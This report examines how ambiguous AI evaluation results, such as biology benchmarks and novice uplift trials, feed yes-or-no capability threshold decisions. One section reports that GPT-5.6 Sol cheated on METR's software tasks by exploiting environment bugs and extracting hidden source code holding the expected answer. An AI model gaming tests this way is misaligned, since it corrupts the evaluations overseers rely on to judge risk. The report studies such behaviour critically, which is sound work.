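# Evidence-based AI policy under uncertainty: from unclear evaluation results to threshold decisions

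## Why do yes-or-no decisions fit AI evaluation results badly?

Evidence-based AI policy bases decisions about AI models on tests of what the models can do and studies of their effects. Many of these decisions have only two possible answers, such as whether a developer releases a model, whether it switches on a safeguard (a measure that limits misuse or theft of a model, such as a filter on dangerous requests), and whether a legal duty applies to a company. But the evidence consists of scores, ranges and probabilities, often from tests with conflicting results, and newer models may appear before researchers finish studying the old ones.

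Suppose a developer has just trained a new model and must decide whether it needs stricter safeguards against misuse in biology. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, according to a researcher writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Test results can conflict, but the developer still has to pick one setting for its safeguards. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer, the same researcher helped to run a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which found no significant effect of AI help on success across three core tasks combined.

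### Thresholds and the tests behind them

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI model can do or of what people can do with it. The cheapest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models, often against human experts. Other evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. The strongest design for an uplift study is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the treatment.

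Developers connect such tests to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, fixed in advance, at which stricter safeguards become due. They attach an if-then commitment to the threshold, promising to take a stated measure if a stated capability or result appears. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. Its threshold, which it calls a "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may offer a model with that ability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions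 should not deploy the model or even store it.

This form of commitment appeals partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability will arrive very soon will expect the commitment to provide real protection, while a sceptic will expect it to require little beyond the testing. A fixed threshold also helps a company plan, because it can estimate when its models will reach it and hire accordingly.

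A threshold forces a two-way choice. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a Claude model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, or if they had passed it and the stricter safeguards were in place. When nobody can tell which side of the threshold a model is on, the stricter rule in effect applies, because the lighter one requires showing that the model is far enough away. Anthropic reported its July 2026 verdict on Claude Opus 5 in the same two-way form. It treats the model as having the abilities of its CB-1 threshold, which concerns the synthesis of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not those of the higher threshold, CB-2.

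Some rules avoid the measurement problem by setting a threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to count, so most models fall clearly on one side of the threshold. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, points out that developers can now improve a model by using more compute while it answers. This makes training compute a less reliable indicator of what the model can do.

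Developers can sometimes avoid an all-or-nothing decision by releasing a model in stages or only to vetted users. If the model stays on their own servers, they can also tighten a filter later. But each stage still requires a yes-or-no decision, and developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them.

Another difficulty is that most of the quick tests set the model a task strictly easier than the one the threshold describes, such as answering questions about biology. If the model does badly, the developer can make a rule-out argument that it is safely below the threshold. A good score defeats that argument but doesn't show that the model could guide a novice through the real task. Until recently, models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, so the rule-out argument worked. They now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy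 Version 3.0* (2026) calls the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests support neither a strong claim of low risk nor one of high risk.

### Too few observations

A result can be uncertain because the test included few people or tasks, because of how the testers scored it, or because the test may not represent the real danger. These problems need different remedies, and the usual statistics fully capture only the first.

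Human uplift studies often have few participants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 participants per group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied novices on computer-based tasks, had 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds for its written and multiple-choice questions. Another 47 people, with scientific training, worked on the coding tasks, typically completing one each.

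A hypothetical trial shows how little can be concluded from such numbers (all its statistics were calculated for this report). It randomly assigns 40 novices to two groups, 20 working with an AI model and 20 with the internet alone. Six people in the AI group (30%) complete the task, compared with three in the internet group (15%). The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, is therefore 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

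The estimated risk ratio of 2 is imprecise, as its 95% confidence interval shows. Such an interval is computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a risk ratio, the usual method works with logarithms. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from trial to trial, is √(1/6 − 1/20 + 1/3 − 1/20) = 0.63. The 95% interval is 0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.63, which converts back to risk ratios from about 0.6 to 6.9. The data are therefore compatible with AI help that cuts the success rate by two fifths and with AI help that multiplies it almost sevenfold.

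The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the treatment made no difference. In the example it is about 0.45 (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so they would report that this trial found no significant effect. But the trial also had low statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true success rates were 30% and 15%, its power would be about 12%, and reaching the customary 80% would take roughly 130 people in each group.

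A credible interval is a range that holds the true value with a stated probability, given a model, prior assumptions and the data. This is close to what most readers think a confidence interval is. If the analyst assumes beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the 95% credible interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.6 to 6, and the probability that AI help raises the success rate at all is about 86%. An analyst could therefore describe the results from the same 40 people as "no significant effect" or "probably helps", and a developer could quote either one to defend the decision it preferred.

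### Choices in scoring

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and ran into a problem that a larger sample would not have removed. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long a human would need for the task, not how long the model runs.

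The model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and then had to decide how to count cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
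|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval around the standard estimate contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers only the uncertainty that remains after a scoring rule is chosen, and the choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 23 (own calculation). Discarding the attempts also brings back the shortage of observations, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

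None of the rules is clearly right. If a model digs out a hidden answer, counting a success credits it with work it did not do. But the model might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed, in which case counting a failure understates its ability. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still gave a yes-or-no verdict that the model does not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

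### Whether the test stands for the danger

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the biological question, in which people without expertise would try to produce and release an actual weapon, some with the AI model and some without. Carnegie Endowment describes this experiment as the ideal that practical tests approximate. Laboratory work on harmless substitutes is the closer approximation, and question sets are further removed. Laws, treaties and the danger of publishing a realistic study's findings also push evaluators toward less realistic tests. Each approximation could give a different result from the ideal experiment.

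Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. After this training, the models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

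In biology, evaluation results could overstate or understate a model's ability. Benchmarks can overstate it if the model has seen similar questions in training, and multiple-choice formats let the model find answers by shortcuts. Trials with people can understate it, since they also measure how well participants use the model. METR notes that 40% of participants in the 2025 laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or user training, and a test with weak elicitation understates that ability.

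Evaluations may also leave out some stages of an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most evaluations concern the design and production of a pathogen in a laboratory, while the operational side of an attack has had less study. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, made a chemical agent but failed to release it as planned. A test confined to laboratory steps would miss any help an AI model might give with the release. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval but still would not measure that help.

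### Acting early or waiting

More research could reduce all three kinds of uncertainty, but it takes time, and people are using the models in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early risk ineffective or harmful interventions, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, and how much evidence a law should require remains in dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points AI researchers agree on, suggests that governments could meanwhile have frontier developers report more of the information that researchers need.

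Evidence can also go out of date while decision-makers wait for it. Developers launched four new frontier models while the 2025 laboratory trial was under way. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, whereas models from 2026 advised more accurately. A decision-maker who waited for that trial got careful evidence about models that were no longer the best available.

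Biology is the best-studied case of the dilemma, partly because developers set thresholds there first. By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had thresholds covering biological weapons, and Anthropic had made bioweapons its first area of evaluation. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, so there are actual decisions to examine as well as written policies.

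The other reason is the quality of the trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives the full account of an eight-week randomised laboratory trial run by the organisation Active Site. The researchers registered the trial publicly before participants began work. Benchmark scores also compare models from the same period with human experts, so researchers can compare a model's measured knowledge of laboratory work with what novices managed to do with its help.

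## What did the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices find?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices, of whom 77 had AI models and the internet and 76 had the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. The findings do not all carry equal weight, because the researchers planned some analyses in advance and added others after learning how few people had finished.

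### Participants and tasks

The researchers recruited adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Undergraduates made up 81% of the group, and half of the participants had a background in biological subjects, so many were new to the laboratory but not to biology. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, against a norm of 100. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end.

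All participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence, which models how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and get cells to produce a harmless virus (virus production). The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. For safety, the researchers did not let participants carry the product of one task into the next.

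Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had to work out which equipment to use and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could make unlimited attempts and work on several tasks at once, but they had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so participants couldn't ask other people for help. The AI group had all of this plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available to the group in the sixth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before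 the end.

All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before random assignment, which gave them a common starting point. The researchers forbade homework, so participants could use the models only during sessions. In the exit survey, four people in the internet group admitted using AI at some point, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

### Protection against bias

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected the samples, which were labeled only with a secret code. The researchers mixed samples from both groups before assessing them, so an assessor who expected AI to help could not have judged the AI group's borderline samples more generously. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the groups, using a public source of random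 numbers that outsiders can check.

The researchers publicly registered the trial's design before it began. They registered the detailed statistical plan during the study, before they learned who was in which group. On the second day, they relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up because few people were meeting it. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they judged that the small amounts of material they had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. All of these changes affect the results, but the researchers made them without knowing which group would benefit.

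The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI developers), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The researchers say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They also thank staff at six AI companies for help with design and operations. The industry therefore helped fund and advise a study of its own products. Blinded assessment and public registration limit how far this involvement could have influenced the results, but they cannot remove any influence on the choice of tasks.

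### The planned results

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, since failing any one would stop someone from building a virus. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people completed all three tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, the ratio would have been about 1.18 (own calculation). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial organisers' plain-language summary, also warns that one or two lucky participants can swing this result.

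Success at individual tasks was more common, except in measuring RNA.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
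| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, at 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059). The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of AI, and had registered this choice in advance because they wanted to know whether AI helps. A two-sided test, which also counts differences against AI, would give a p-value of about 0.10 (own calculation).

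The researchers also planned a supporting analysis of people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among these 128 participants, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, and the p-value fell to 0.025. Dropping people after random assignment can distort a comparison if one group loses more people, or different people, than the other. The groups lost 13 and 12 people, so this is probably a minor concern.

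The number of comparisons is a bigger reason for caution. The researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for multiple tests, because they considered each task to reflect a distinct skill. If AI made no difference and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value falling below 0.05 would be about 19% (own calculation). The two-sided p-value for cell culture among regular attenders would be about 0.05, the usual cut-off (own calculation).

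People in the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than those in the internet group (95% confidence interval one to 11 days). Successful participants needed a median of three attempts in the AI group and four in the internet group. These results make a real effect on cell culture more plausible, but they aren't independent confirmation because they come from the same people doing the same task. The researchers found no significant difference in speed for the other core tasks.

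### The analyses added afterwards

Researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and some will produce an apparent effect by chance. A plan fixed in advance prevents them from choosing the method that gives the most interesting answer. Analyses added later can still be sound, but readers have to judge the choice of method as well as the result.

The most important later analysis combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model estimated each participant's skill and each task's difficulty, and used the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. It therefore drew on hundreds of successes and failures, not just the nine people who finished the core sequence. For the core sequence, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

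Counting the participants who finished the whole sequence gives a risk ratio of 0.79, while pooling the tasks gives 1.32 from the same data. The pooled figure is higher because the AI group did better at cell culture and virus production, and pooling uses those results to estimate success on the whole sequence. The ranges around the two estimates overlap heavily, so the estimates do not contradict each other.

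The researchers also used the statistical model to predict the effect of AI help on a "typical" task of this kind, including tasks outside the trial. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), which is the basis for their statement that AI help increased success about 1.4-fold. This estimate is easy to confuse with the result for the core sequence, partly because the two intervals have the same upper end.

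Pooling works well if AI has broadly similar effects on all the tasks. Its effects may differ, because in the participants' conversations the AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but made frequent errors in cloning. In the method's favour, the researchers chose among four versions of the statistical model by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, and the versions broadly agreed on the pooled effect. But all four used data from the same 153 people, so their agreement is little evidence that a second trial would find the same thing.

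Another set of analyses looked at partial progress. The researchers had registered one intermediate milestone per task. More people in the AI group reached it in cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement, while the groups were almost level in virus production (13.0% against 13.2%). The researchers then split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 steps in its summary, with the same exception.)

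The 21 steps provide weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. The researchers accounted for this by modelling how far each person got in each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress, and they class this finding as exploratory. They suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, but the eight-week trial could not test this.

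### How participants used the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual totals over the whole study ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. The researchers found that 40% of the group never uploaded an image, but they could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, so anyone who sent images only to Claude would appear to have sent none.

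People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship between more AI use and more success, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval is wide and participants chose how much to use the models. Some may have asked more questions because their experiments were failing, which would hide a benefit. Non-verbal reasoning predicted success more clearly, and each one-standard-deviation increase in test score was associated with nearly double the odds of success.

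Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be because many laboratory skills, such as avoiding contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

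The AI group did worst, relative to the internet group, on cloning. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which needs no manual skill. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues later reconstructed what happened to the AI group at this point. They found from the participants' notebooks that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used a wrong combination. The original data had suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill, since 56 of the 60 who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used an unsuitable method, which left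 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56 (the second figure is this report's calculation).

The reanalysis weakens the argument that missing hands-on skill held back most of the novices. Part of the problem was bad advice on a purely computational question, and a better model could fix that without teaching anyone to handle laboratory equipment. But the 29 people who made the right choices may have been more capable than the rest. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the others might have failed at the practical stage even with the right materials and method. The 41% figure covers only the AI group, so it does not by itself measure how much more AI helped than the internet did.

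### The limits of the trial

The trial made several parts of the work easier than they would be in reality. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified the cloning task and did not require anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. They also chose a virus that is easier to build than some dangerous ones. They caution that participants who succeeded at separate tasks could not necessarily set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project.

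The trial may also have been harder than real life because participants had 156 hours in total and could not study at home. The researchers note that longer trials, more training in how to use AI, or software built around a model to guide the user might give different results. They therefore warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The individual results are also harder to interpret because the tasks affected one another. Participants chose how to divide their time, and some tasks opened later than others. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so any help with cell culture gave more people that chance. The higher success rate in virus production could therefore partly reflect help with cell culture.

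The most serious statistical problem was that far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, or about 14 and 31 people (own calculation). The actual numbers were five and four. The researchers had sized the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference they expected. They calculated afterwards that, with so few finishers, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

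The researchers had expected AI to raise success at cloning by 27 percentage points and at cell culture by only five, but the AI group did about three points worse at cloning and almost 14 points better at cell culture. Pilot tests and expert advice had misled the researchers about how hard the work would be for novices. The forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* had also expected higher success rates.

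### The smaller trial at Los Alamos

An earlier project had already shown how hard such experiments are to design. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a joint study with OpenAI in July 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024). OpenAI said the study would test both experts and novices using GPT-4o, which can process images and speech as well as text.

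The published study was a much smaller pilot. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten Los Alamos employees without laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group used the internet, and the other also had OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, the participants had to genetically modify harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin.

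The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The researchers then switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve that problem, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group completed the work, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had completed it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. Even the larger gap on the first attempt could easily arise by chance if AI made no difference (two-sided p-value of about 0.52, own calculation). An expert also helped participants who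 got stuck, so the success rates do not measure what novices could do without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift and say the study was too small for statistically significant results. Los Alamos National Laboratory went further in its own account, saying the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills, but the data support the more cautious description.

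The pilot also helps to explain the larger trial's result. If most people in the control group can finish a task, AI has little room to improve on their results. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their pilot task had this weakness, and they recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI. The core sequence of the 2025 trial met that condition, but almost nobody in the AI group could complete it either. A task that is too hard for both groups can also hide a moderate benefit.

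Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance at all. They say that people and circumstances vary too much, and that researchers learn more from closely observing how novices use AI and where they go wrong. The red-button problem is a good example of what a success rate would have missed. But random assignment accounts for differences between people if the groups are large enough, and observing only an AI group cannot show whether it did better than it would have with the internet alone. Their argument also depends on the assumption that nobody currently needs a go-or-no-go answer from an uplift study, but developers with capability thresholds have to make such decisions.

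### No published trial with 2026 models

Searches of preprints and news up to early October 2026 found no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The searches did not cover developers' system cards (the documents that accompany new models) or the UK AI Security Institute's publications, so such a trial may have been reported there.

A new trial might find a larger effect, since 2026 models give more accurate advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that these models handle poorly written questions, which novices tend to write, much better than the 2025 models did. But better answers to questions from an old trial do not show that novices' experiments would succeed more often. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes limited practical know-how and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

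## Why do other tests of AI in biology give a different picture?

AI models outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory work, and novices who use the models answer several times as many such questions correctly as novices with only the internet. The 2025 laboratory trial found no effect of that size on experiments, although its participants used many of the same models. The two kinds of test measure different things, which explains part of the difference. The rest has plausible explanations, but the studies so far cannot separate them.

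*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes biological misuse as a chain of stages that starts with a malicious intention and an idea, continues through design and laboratory production, and ends with release. Each kind of test covers only part of this chain.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for the model alone | Whether the model answers set questions or completes set computer tasks | The user, and all physical work |
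| Novices answering benchmark questions with AI | Whether people can get correct answers with the model's help | Working out what to ask, and all physical work |
| Planning exercise | How good a written plan or set of instructions looks to a judge | Whether the person could carry it out |
| Hands-on trial | Whether novices complete laboratory tasks | Obtaining equipment and materials, joining the steps together, and release |

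### Models answering questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. The questions cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but exclude overtly hazardous material. Its developer, SecureBio, also tests new models for biological risks before their release.

A question of this type lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Even good performance on individual statements therefore produces a low score. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get the whole question right only about 24% of the time (own calculation, assuming independent errors).

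*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a higher score than any expert had achieved on the test. The test developer's most recent available figure is about 54%, for the OpenAI model described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

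Open-weight models, which people can run on their own servers, can now get high scores too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, an open-weight model, a score of 52% on the text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

The comparison with experts also has limits. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, and many answered only some of the questions. In a real laboratory, they could ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. The models have therefore beaten experts working alone under a time limit, which is impressive but is a lower standard than beating experts who have the support of a laboratory.

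The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes similar results on the institute's own question sets. In mid-2024, the institute first saw a model beat experts at troubleshooting experiments. By late 2025, every leading model it tested did so. Experts averaged 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, or somewhat above 80% (own calculation). AI models grade these answers, and the institute is still checking how reliable such grading is. It also warns that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a PhD can give.

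### Novices answering questions with AI

A model's knowledge helps novices only if they can get it out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on eight benchmarks. At least five came from SecureBio, whose staff also took part in the study. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

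In the study by Zhang and colleagues, statistically adjusted accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% among novices with AI. The AI group was therefore right about three and a half times as often (own calculation), which is a large effect. The paper reports that this group was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

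On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. The lower score is no better than guessing, since a random answer to a question with four statements would be right about 6% of the time (own calculation). Up to 90 minutes of internet searching apparently gave novices very little they could use. Novices with AI also outscored the experts, who averaged 22.2% in this comparison. Novices had more time per question than the experts, but the extra time alone cannot explain this result because the novices without AI had it too.

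Results on the other benchmarks varied. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 41.3%, ahead of the internet group (10.4%) and experts (31.0%). On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored higher than novices with AI (32.5% against 25.3%).

The only benchmark without a gain was a long virology task, on which the AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit of AI, because participants no longer needed help finding the right source. If they are right, AI would add less for someone who already has good instructions. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

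Novices using AI often scored lower than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. On the human pathogen test, the novices matched the models' average score.

People working with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, while even the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. However, the comparison used only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants had found questions from the benchmark posted in full online. The result is therefore poor evidence that people and models do better together.

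The study's biggest weakness is that the same ten people produced all the results on the written and multiple-choice benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in their general ability. But we cannot learn how well other novices would use the models by giving the same ten people more questions. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and they may have got more out of the models than a typical novice would.

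### Plans and instructions on paper

In planning exercises, participants write a document that judges then score. In one of the first, in 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used AI models to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group that used only the internet. Peppin and colleagues call this missing baseline critical, because a model adds little danger by providing information that a search engine also finds.

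The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made that comparison in an exercise published in 2024. According to Peppin and colleagues, it recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and AI, and randomly assigned teams to use either the internet or the internet plus a language model. The teams with AI did not produce significantly higher-scoring plans, though there were fewer plans to compare than participants because people worked in teams. OpenAI's 2024 study, with 100 participants, also found no statistically significant uplift.

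The UK AI Security Institute has since found a large effect on a narrower task. Non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scored the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that at least one essential component was missing. It then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

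An odds ratio of 4.7 does not show how often people succeeded. It could reflect a rise from 1% to about 4.5% or from 50% to about 82% (own calculation), which would have very different implications for safety. The result also does not contradict RAND's, because the institute probably tested more capable models and a protocol for one procedure is much easier to get right than a plan for a whole attack. RAND's exercise is now mainly useful as a record of what earlier models could do.

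### Explanations for the gap

Odds ratios and risk ratios from the same data can look quite different, so screen and laboratory results need to be compared on a common scale. Converted to odds ratios, the 2025 laboratory trial's results for the three core tasks and the full sequence range from about 0.8 to 1.8 (own calculation). The highest is for cell culture, and its 95% confidence interval, from about 0.9 to 3.5, overlaps with the interval in Zhang and colleagues' study, which begins at 2.63. The gap could therefore be smaller than it looks, but the estimated effect is still considerably weaker in the laboratory.

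The age of the models cannot explain the gap, because participants in both studies used many of the same models. Refusals are also unlikely to explain it, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers.

Hands-on skill may partly explain the difference, because a benchmark question requires only the right answer, while a laboratory task also requires carrying out the work. However, the reanalysis of the 2025 trial by Rodriguez and colleagues showed that, in the cloning task, more people in the AI group failed after making unsuitable choices than after making workable ones.

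The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This would be evidence that a lack of manual skill is not a firm barrier. However, the institute gives no success rates and does not compare the novices with a group that had only the internet. The novices who used the model more may also have been more motivated or more able, and the 2025 trial found no significant link between use and success.

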